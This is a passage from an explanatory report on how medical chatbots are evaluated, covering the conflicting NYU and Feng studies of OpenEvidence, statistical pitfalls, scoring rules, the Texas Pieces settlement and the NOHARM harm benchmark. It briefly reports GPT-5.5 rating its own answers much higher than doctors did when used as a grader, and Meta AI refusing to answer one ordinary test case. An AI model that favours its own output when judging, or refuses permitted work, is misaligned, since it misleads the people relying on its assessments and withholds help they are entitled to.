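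|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Usefulness in care | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7 points on accuracy have a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 30.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each tie counts as half a win, OpenEvidence won about 62% of its comparisons (50 + 24.7 ÷ 2). That is a solid lead, but it doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was accurate 62% of the time or that the losing answers were wrong.

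The largest lead was on source quality, but the doctors who graded it could not see the sources. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which gave the doctors some evidence to judge by. They may also have assumed that answers they liked had better sources. Their agreement on which answer was easier to check was barely above chance (kappa = 0.09).

### Did each side win on its own questions?

The most obvious explanation is that each study's questions suited its winner. The NYU study used questions from people who had chosen to ask a GPT service, while Feng's used questions from people who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may take different kinds of questions to different tools, and that OpenEvidence has tuned its product for its own users.

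They also left out follow-up questions and requests to translate, summarise or write documents. That makes sense in a test of clinical advice, but many doctors use general-purpose models for these tasks.

Feng and colleagues tested the explanation by having doctors compare answers to 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenEvidence still led on all five qualities, though its win difference on accuracy was 14.1 points (confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3), down from 24.7. Questions from its own users may have helped it, but they can't explain the whole lead.

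NYU also used a sample of HealthBench questions and found OpenEvidence behind all three general-purpose models. Since both teams drew their questions from the same benchmark, their HealthBench results probably differed mainly because of the grading or the versions of the products.

Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, offered another explanation. He told the health news site STAT that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions and that the ones in Feng's study were far longer (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The published examples do not fit this well. Feng and colleagues list 20 randomly chosen OpenEvidence questions from their study, which average about 13 words. The longest has 30, and one is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". NYU's questions would have to be extremely short for these to count as far longer.

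The kind of question can still change a ranking greatly. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested OpenEvidence and nine other systems in Chinese. OpenEvidence came seventh when the prompt stated the clinical question and the necessary facts, but first when the prompt contained a full laboratory report and left the system to find the problem. The general-purpose models had no comparable search of medical sources, so their low scores do not show how well they would do with one.

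### Versions, browsers and prompts

NYU tested the February 2026 version of OpenEvidence on its hospital questions, and Feng and colleagues tested the version available on 15 June. The company doesn't publish version numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the product had changed. GPT and Claude also had newer versions in the second study. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore the closest comparison. It went from comfortably ahead of OpenEvidence to behind it. OpenEvidence may have improved over those four months, which could explain some of that change, but neither study tested both versions.

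How the researchers collected the answers may also have affected the rankings. OpenEvidence did not offer NYU an API, so the team typed in every question and copied every answer. Feng and colleagues had an API, which they say they used partly because copying from the web page can spoil the formatting or cut an answer short. They then displayed all the answers in the same style. If copying damaged the layout of OpenEvidence's answers at NYU, it would have lowered their clarity scores most, and clarity was where those answers did worst. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but anyone with the original web pages and the copied text could check.

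Both teams let the general-purpose models search the web and set their temperature to zero. Feng and colleagues gave the models few instructions about clinical work, so better prompts might have raised their scores, as they might have in the Doctorina study. This possibility matters most to a hospital that would write its own instructions for a general-purpose model.

### Twelve graders or 149

Feng and colleagues suggest that NYU had too few graders, all from one institution. The small number alone is not a convincing explanation, because all 12 ranked the three general-purpose models above both clinical AI tools. If each doctor had been equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all 12 choosing the general-purpose models would have been 1 in 4,096. But colleagues may share a preference for a certain kind of answer, and adding more graders from the same institution would not remove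 it.

Feng's panel was larger and more varied, with doctors in 36 states, but it was also highly self-selected. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Doctors who agree to compare AI answers for a fee may judge them differently from other doctors.

Loyalty to OpenEvidence explains little of its lead, since doctors who had never had an account with the company also preferred its answers. About half of the graders had accounts, and they might have recognised its style even without a name on the answer. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among these graders and 22.6 among those who had never had an account, so familiarity may have added to the lead. These figures combine the graders who saw citations with those who didn't.

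Having doctors grade answers in their own specialty should make the accuracy grades better, since doctors miss more mistakes outside their field. But neither study had both matched and unmatched doctors grade the same answers, so nobody knows whether matching changed the ranking. Feng's graders typically spent just over two minutes grading a pair of answers on all five qualities, which is too little time for even a specialist to look up many claims.

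### Length, layout and scoring

Answer length affected the grades in Feng's study, as it has in other studies where doctors graded answers. The table shows each system's win difference on accuracy, first when its answer was the longer of the two and then when it was the shorter.

| System | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
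| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

OpenEvidence led either way, so length cannot explain its first place. Length probably helps explain GPT-5.5's last place, since GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and did about as well as its opponents when it wrote the longer one. A prompt that asked GPT-5.5 for more detail might have changed the order of the general-purpose models.

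The two panels also judged different qualities. NYU asked about clarity, where OpenEvidence scored lowest. Feng and colleagues instead asked about source quality and ease of checking, which should favour a product that relies on citations. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that a broad ranking by clinicians favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. The blogger galsapir (2026) makes a related objection to the NYU study in *what did they actually measure?*, arguing that short, citation-based answers are closer to a feature of a reference tool than a fault in its clarity.

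This explains only part of the reversal, since both panels also judged accuracy and completeness. The studies may be closer on accuracy than their headlines suggest. The NYU paper describes OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable with that of the other systems, and the notes in the study show few factual errors. The studies do conflict on completeness. Feng's graders found OpenEvidence the most complete, while NYU's graders left 15 notes about missing clinical content in its answers, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude and 4 for Gemini.

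Average scores and pairwise comparisons can also rank products in opposite orders based on the same answers. Suppose product A scores 4 and product B scores 3 on 60 questions. On another 25, A scores 1 and B scores 4, and on the remaining 15, both score 4. A wins more pairwise comparisons, 60 to 25, but B has the higher average score, 3.40 to 3.25.

- In pairwise comparisons, A wins 60 times, loses 25 times and has a win difference of +35 points.
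- On average scores, A gets 3.25 and B gets 3.40, so B is ahead.

Feng's data make it unlikely that OpenEvidence won often by a little and sometimes lost badly. When Feng's team counted only answers that doctors had called "much better", OpenEvidence still led on all five qualities. Its win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points, so most of its lead on accuracy came from doctors who found it somewhat better. Claude was next at 2.8 points, and the two products' confidence intervals overlap.

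### The models' verdict on the same answers

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the doctors' comparisons. These models received the same pairs of answers, without citations or system names, and judged the same five qualities.

The model graders generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best. This supports its first-place ranking, since a model grader has no account with the company and receives no fee. It also suggests that NYU's use of model graders on HealthBench does not by itself explain why OpenEvidence ranked behind other products there. However, NYU's graders used HealthBench's rubrics, and a model may prefer one answer in a direct comparison but give it fewer points on a rubric.

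Below first place, the models' rankings agreed poorly with the doctors'. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Four systems make six pairs, so tau shows how many pairs a grader put in the same order as the doctors.

| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the doctors' order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
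| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

A grader that ranked the systems at random would match the doctors on three pairs on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, largely because it rated its own answers much higher than the doctors did, especially for accuracy and usefulness. Combining the three models did not solve the problem.

These figures slightly overstate the disagreement. A model that ranked Claude and Gemini in the reverse order would be counted as disagreeing with the doctors on that pair, even though the doctors' accuracy ratings for the two were almost identical.

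Feng and colleagues also found the models overconfident, because the models' win differences were more extreme than the doctors'. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to reserve ties for answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable". A grader who follows that instruction will declare more winners than a busy doctor who can choose "about equal".

### The demand for a retraction

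OpenEvidence publicly attacked the NYU study and wrote to *Nature Medicine*'s editors to demand a retraction and an apology. Its objections concerned contamination, the choice of questions and a conflict of interest.

OpenEvidence argued that general-purpose models had already seen the public benchmarks. It tried to demonstrate this by putting common benchmark questions to other models, as Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering*. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on test answers. The objection is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, and a peer reviewer had raised it before publication, but it doesn't apply to the hospital questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence's position has looked less principled since September, when it promoted its own perfect score on half of MedQA.

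OpenEvidence's criticism of the hospital questions is stronger. It said the authors had not clearly explained how they chose them. The authors say they sampled the 100 questions from the hospital's service, but they published only examples, so outsiders can't check whether the set was typical. UpToDate similarly complained that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, also said that model graders tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble their own.

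OpenEvidence alleged a conflict of interest involving a possible rival product. It said that the NYU authors had asked for API access to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Spichak reports that the authors first submitted the study on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it came out. Without the date of the API request, the submission date doesn't settle whether the allegation is right. Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required.

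If NYU was developing a rival, readers should know, but that would not show that the 12 blinded doctors graded unfairly. The same standard applies to Feng's study. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached Feng's team three days after the NYU paper came out, and that the team posted its results less than two weeks later. A company is more likely to offer its questions and pay for graders when it expects to do well. But none of the researchers was affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings.

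*Nature Medicine* has since published a critical comment by Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. In November, Zhao and colleagues cited the comment as a challenge to the NYU conclusion, based on the benchmarks' limited scope. They also cited the NYU paper, without mentioning a retraction or correction.

### What both studies support

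In both studies, doctors disagreed considerably about individual answers. NYU's graders were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but on a four-point scale, two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. Agreement on exact scores, corrected for chance, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Feng's panel agreed somewhat more on four of the five qualities, though its kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 were still low. Averaging hundreds of ratings can still produce a clear ranking, as it did in both studies, but one doctor's preference for one answer is weak evidence of which product is better.

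The products were also closer than the headlines implied. All six systems in the NYU study averaged more than 3 out of 4. Gemini averaged 0.38 points higher than OpenEvidence, a gap equivalent to a panel marking OpenEvidence one point lower on 38% of ratings and the same on the rest. In Feng's study, doctors saw no difference in accuracy in four out of ten comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, the best and worst systems on that measure. Both panels found Gemini and Claude about equally accurate or close in overall quality.

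Neither study supports choosing a system just because it is medical or general-purpose. Adam Rodman, the physician quoted earlier, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. His approach fits the two studies' results better than a single ranking does, though neither study tested it directly.

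Researchers could learn much more about why the rankings reversed by exchanging answers. NYU's 12 doctors could grade the answers that Feng and colleagues have released. If the doctors still preferred the general-purpose models, the graders would be a likely cause of the reversal. If they preferred OpenEvidence, the cause would more likely be the questions or the product versions. Feng's specialists could grade NYU's answers in the same way, but only if NYU shared them. Researchers wouldn't learn much from either exchange about the products now on sale, because OpenEvidence has replaced its default model since June and the general-purpose models have successors too.

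## What is usually missing from a published comparison?

Many published comparisons of medical chatbots leave out details such as the product names, the dates and a description of the graders. Both June studies included these, so readers could weigh one study against the other. Many comparisons also use too few cases to support their rankings.

### Three reviews of the research

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 evaluations published between 2022 and 2024. Only 5% used data from real patients, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Inside Precision Medicine relays a comparison of such tests to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire. The comparison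 is a little harsh, because an inexpensive test can at least rule out the worst models.

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reporting in 137 studies of chatbots' health advice. In 136 of them, readers could not identify the version of the model. Only 54 gave the date when the researchers questioned the chatbot, so at least 82 gave neither an identifiable version nor a date. In 89 studies (65%), the researchers judged subjectively whether the chatbot had done well.

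*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI and rated 63 of them (76%) at high risk of bias. The main reasons were small test sets, some with only six cases, and undisclosed training data, so nobody could rule out that the models had been trained on the test cases. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the high-risk and low-risk studies, and a high risk of bias does not mean that a study exaggerated.

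Only 17 of the 83 studies compared a model with physicians. Physicians were 9.9 percentage points more accurate overall, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 22.0. The interval includes zero, so the difference was not statistically significant, but it also includes a 22-point lead for physicians, so the result does not show that models and physicians were equally accurate. Expert physicians had a clear lead of 15.8 points over the models.

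None of these reviews covers research after mid-2024, and most of the studies in Takita's review tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the reviews are poor evidence about the accuracy of current models. Reporting may also have improved since then.

### 90% of how many questions?

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A different set of 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual formula for the 95% confidence interval is:

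score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100), or 5.9 points, so the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. A score of 450 out of 500 is also 90%, but the margin is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Very small tests need a slightly different formula, and their intervals are very wide. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, a study from September 2026, Grok identified 13 of 15 childhood rashes, Gemini 12 and ChatGPT 9. Grok's score of 86.7% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 62% to 96%, and ChatGPT's 60.0% with about 36% to 80%. The researchers warn that their results are not a reproducible ranking.

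A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for faulty scoring. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, used a program that accepted only exact matches with the answer key. It recorded 168 "reasoning failures", cases where a model was wrong even with the relevant policy text in front of it. The researchers read the answers and found that models had lost marks for writing "2–6" with a longer dash than the key, or for adding "only if" to a correct phrase. When they reran the eleven affected questions with fixed options, the count fell to 77. Adding more questions scored in the same way would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

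### Two systems, the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, their total scores don't show how often one was right and the other wrong, which is the most useful information. Suppose A gets 450 of 500 questions right (90%) and B gets 430 (86%). The table shows two of the ways this could happen.

| | Similar systems | Different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 425 | 390 |
| Only A right | 25 | 60 |
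| Only B right | 5 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 10 |

A paired test such as McNemar's, which McKinney and colleagues describe, counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that was right. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then happen about once in 3,000 tests, so A is almost certainly better on this kind of question. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen about 6% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence that A is better, even though the lead is the same four points.

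The separate confidence intervals don't show this difference because they are the same in both columns, 87.4% to 92.6% for A and 83.0% to 89.0% for B. A reader who noticed that they overlap might wrongly dismiss A's lead in the first column.

In the Doctorina study in Poland, Nkansah and colleagues report that Doctorina and Kimi K3 were both right or both wrong on the first diagnosis in 121 of 150 cases. Doctorina alone was right in 17 cases and Kimi K3 alone in 12. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 46% of the time. Readers can calculate this only when researchers publish the results case by case or, as here, report how often each system alone was right.

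### Chance winners

Testing more systems makes it more likely that one of them will do well by luck. Suppose ten chatbots all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a test of 100 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 86% on average and the worst about 74%. The developer of the top chatbot could announce a 12-point lead over the weakest, but a repeat of the test would probably produce a different winner.

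The same happens with subgroups. If two systems are equally good and researchers compare them separately in 20 specialties, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company could then truthfully report that its product was "significantly better in cardiology". Researchers can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a result would need a p-value below 0.0025.

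Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina with five rivals, counting the doctors as one, on four outcomes, which makes 20 comparisons. Doctorina led Claude Opus 5 by 8.0 points on the first diagnosis, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.3. That would be significant in a study with a single comparison, but the intervals aren't adjusted for the other 19. When the researchers used Doctorina's other eligible run, the interval became −0.7 to 14.0, which includes zero. They rightly label the comparisons with general-purpose models exploratory, but a reader who sees only the ranking will miss that label.

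### The same system, run again

The same chatbot can also score differently each time it takes the same test. Suppose it always gets 80 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It will average 90% over many runs, but most single runs will score between 86% and 94%. Two runs would differ by four points or more about 27% of the time, so a new version that scored four points higher might be no better than the old one.

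Averaging several runs reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it doesn't replace a larger set of questions. A chatbot that answers 100 questions five times produces 500 answers, but its score still depends on which 100 questions the testers chose. Reports that give only the number of responses can make a test look much larger than it was.

### "Wrong 80 per cent of the time"

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, shows how much a headline can depend on the scoring rule. It tested 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. It then received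 more information and answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

Many of the questions had several correct options. The models answered in their own words, and a medical student matched each answer to the options in the manual. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, said that every model had failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Cha wrote that the models "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time", and *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described the failures as missed diagnoses. But a model can fail under this rule without missing the diagnosis. For example, if the manual lists five possible causes of a woman's chest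 pain, a model that names only four of them fails even if those four include the one she has.

Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy of 81% to 90%. They don't state in their methods section how partly correct answers counted towards these figures, but accuracy this high is hard to explain unless those answers earned some credit. The medical newsletter Peter Attia MD reports accuracy of around 75% on the differential diagnosis and gives the other figures in this table.

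| Scoring rule | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Only fully correct answers count | Under 20% | Over 60% |
| Partly correct answers earn credit | About 75% | About 85% to 95% |

The press release contrasts the failure rate of more than 80% with final diagnoses that were correct "more than 90% of the time". These figures appear to come from different rows of the table, so the gap between the stages looks larger than it is under either rule.

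The two figures for the differential diagnosis can both be right. Suppose a question has six options, and a model is right 75% of the time about whether to include each one. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.75⁶, or 18%, so it would fail 82% of such questions. The rule is harsher on answers with more parts. A final diagnosis usually has fewer parts than a list of possible causes, so the rule probably explains some of the gap between the stages.

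Strict scoring has some justification, because the one condition missing from a list may be the one that kills the patient, but this rule scores a missed heart attack the same as a missed pulled muscle. It also fails a model that names every correct condition plus one extra. The failure rate therefore can't support Rao and colleagues' explanation that models settle too early on a single answer. Their broader finding, that the differential diagnosis was the weakest stage, is sounder because it held under both rules. Their regression analysis, which used the accuracy scores, puts that stage 21 points behind the final diagnosis.

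Other researchers have chosen rules between these extremes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a test that gives half a point for a partly correct diagnosis and counts only a model's best answers, up to the number of reference diagnoses. It also takes off a point for each diagnosis beyond a limit, which is ten when there are five reference diagnoses. In that case, a model with four correct diagnoses and one partly correct one would score 4.5 out of 5 if it listed ten diagnoses, but only 2.5 if it listed twelve. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, criticises a rule at the lenient end, which gives full credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of any length.

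Rao and colleagues also combined the five kinds of question into one score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy on five axes, join the points, and divide the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a, b, c, d and e, the score is:

(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

They argue that PrIME-LLM rewards balanced performance and separates models that plain accuracy leaves close together. Its scores are more spread out, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, mostly because the score multiplies accuracies together. A model with 90% on every axis scores 0.81 and one with 81% scores 0.66, so a gap of 0.09 becomes 0.15. PrIME-LLM ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.98. It also doesn't always reward balance. A model with 80% on every axis scores 0.64, but a model with the same average from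 results of 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% scores 0.65. The second model would score 0.60 if its two weak results were not next to each other on the chart.

The researchers did well to run every case three times, correct for the number of comparisons, and report that many differences among the six leading models were not significant. However, the 16,254 responses came from only 29 cases, and the significance test for PrIME-LLM compared the three runs of each model on those same cases. The test shows that the models differed on these cases by more than their run-to-run variation, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other cases.

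The researchers also turned off web search and left optional reasoning settings disabled. As they point out, this allows a controlled comparison of basic models, but many people use chatbots with both features on. All the leading models in the study now have successors.

### Facts that other researchers need

To repeat a test, another team needs to know exactly which version of the model was tested. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name. The test date can help identify the version if the company publishes a history of its changes. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that newer models agreed much more closely with official US advice on preventive care, such as screening, than older ones did, so an undated result from an older model could mislead somebody choosing a chatbot today.

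The researchers also found that agreement with the official advice rose with certain prompts, and that most departures from it came from models avoiding a definite statement. A prompt that demanded a clear recommendation might therefore raise the score without adding any medical knowledge. Readers can't judge whether this happened unless researchers publish the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Readers also need to know whether the chatbot could search the web, since a search may supply current guidelines or the test's answers.

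As with UpToDate in the NYU study, a score can depend on how the testers count refusals, and in a small test a single refusal can change it. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, Meta AI refused to answer one of ten cases, even after the researchers opened a new window. If a chatbot answers nine of ten cases and gets seven right, its score is 78% if the refusal doesn't count and 70% if it counts as wrong. Either rule is defensible, but a comparison is unfair if it uses different rules for different products or doesn't state which rule it used.

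Finally, readers need to know who paid for a comparison, who supplied the questions and who could stop publication. Mass General Brigham discloses that a US government research grant partly funded the Rao study, and that the funder had no role in the study.

### CHART and TRIPOD-LLM

Huo and other researchers used the review of 137 studies to develop CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, which several journals published in 2025. It has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems, for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The *CHART Checklist* lists what researchers should report, including the name and version identifier of each model and chatbot, along with a date. They should also report conflicts of interest, the funder's role, the study protocol, and where readers can find the data and code.

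TRIPOD-LLM covers a wider range of research on language models. McKinney and colleagues describe it as a checklist with items for different study designs and tasks that emphasizes transparency and measures suited to the task. They suggest using such checklists both when designing a study and when writing it up, because it is too late to record the model version once the company has replaced it.

Many journals now require a reporting checklist, but authors can complete one without supplying everything it asks for. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed checklist, has "N/A" beside "Provide a study protocol". Without a protocol, readers can't check whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the results. Rao and colleagues followed STROBE, an older checklist for observational research, but didn't explain the partial credit.

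A checklist also can't make a weak test strong. A team could satisfy every item while reporting that it asked a chatbot made by its own employer one question, once. Authors can't report a version number that the company keeps secret. Journals' requirements also don't apply to sales brochures, where a hospital may first see an accuracy figure.

### A published error rate in Texas

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement over figures of that kind with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. The software is not a chatbot, but it uses generative AI and can make similar mistakes. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*,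 and the company had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that a hallucination here meant an incorrect or misleading output. Somebody has to judge which of these errors are bad enough to count as "critical" or "severe".

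A rate this low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval would still be about 1 in 270. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 370,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that is more than 12,000 hours of work, or about six years for one full-time reviewer. The unit also matters, because if a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 5,000 summaries.

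The Texas Attorney General's Office said its investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that the settlement included no payment and that Texas needed no new AI law to bring the case.

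Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate. It described the agreement as an "assurance of voluntary compliance", not a financial settlement. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, the company said the attorney general's press release "dangerously misrepresents" what it had signed. The two sides agreed on how Pieces would describe its accuracy in future but still disagreed about whether the published rate was right.

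## Does a higher score mean safer advice?

An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, so a chatbot with a higher score can still give more dangerous advice than one with a lower score. Pieces at least reported its worst errors separately.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, and doctors score each error by how much harm it could do, giving 1 point for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one.

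| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 93% |
| Mild errors | 28 | 64 |
| Moderate errors | 6 | 5 |
| Severe errors | 6 | 1 |
| Harm points | 220 | 128 |

Chatbot A makes fewer mistakes, but its expected harm is higher because six of its mistakes are severe. This result depends on the weights. If a moderate error counted 2 points and a severe one 3, A would have 58 points and B 77, and A would look safer. No experiment can establish how many upset stomachs are as bad as one stroke, so anyone who publishes a harm score should publish the weights too.

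Average accuracy also hides rare, grave errors. If a chatbot gives a potentially fatal answer to one question in 1,000, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The NYU study that found no significant difference in harmful answers used 100 questions. A test of that size would miss this chatbot's fatal errors about 90% of the time.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A reply might describe a new blood thinner correctly but never warn that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. A grader who checks only whether its statements are true would give it full marks.

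### How NOHARM counts harm

The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark counts dangerous omissions as well as dangerous advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM*, and the latest version of the paper includes tests from May and June 2026.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details that could identify the patients. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with added details, such as a past illness, that should not affect the advice.

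The team listed what a doctor might do in each case by collecting good and bad suggestions from eight language models and merging the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A good answer should include the actions rated 7 to 9, and leaving one out is an error of omission. It should not include the actions rated 1 to 3, and recommending one is an error of commission. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error only if all three physicians considered the harm severe.

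In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. Its plan was detailed and included careful monitoring, so a hurried reader could easily have accepted it.

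Wu and colleagues' main analysis covers 20 general-purpose and medical models and four clinical AI tools. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The team also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing, and found that inaction could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system would therefore have been safer than doing nothing, but its risk of severe harm was only about a third lower.

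These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answer exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured. The model grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. The share attributed to omissions is therefore probably an overestimate for a tool that doctors use, but a patient acting alone would be less able to fill the gaps.

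Unlike the severe-error rates, NOHARM's overall score depends on weights, and it uses the 1, 8 and 24 from the example above. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights that made the model ranking sufficiently stable. That is a sensible way to get a repeatable ranking, but it does not show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The four clinical AI tools had the lowest rates of severe error and, as a group, scored higher overall than the four best general-purpose models. This agrees more with Feng's study than with NYU's, although NOHARM measures how completely an answer covers the specialists' preferred actions, not which answer doctors like. A prompt that asked for a complete plan raised the general-purpose models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools. The tools still led, but part of their advantage without that prompt may come from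 instructions their developers had already written.

At least two companies have advertised ranking first on NOHARM. AMBOSS's *AI Mode* describes the company's product as the highest-ranked of 31 systems in an earlier version of the benchmark. In July 2026, a rival company's head of medical AI announced its first place in a newer version in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). Both claims can be true because the two versions compared different systems. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools in the latest version, so ranking first among them is weak evidence of being the safest.

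The original version, from December 2025, also compared safety with scores on other tests of AI ability and medical knowledge. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.64, so each test accounted for only about 40% of the variation in safety. The link may be weaker among the leading models alone, because the comparison mixed old and new models, and including some that are poor at everything raises the correlation. The latest version does not repeat this comparison.

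### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is advising more.

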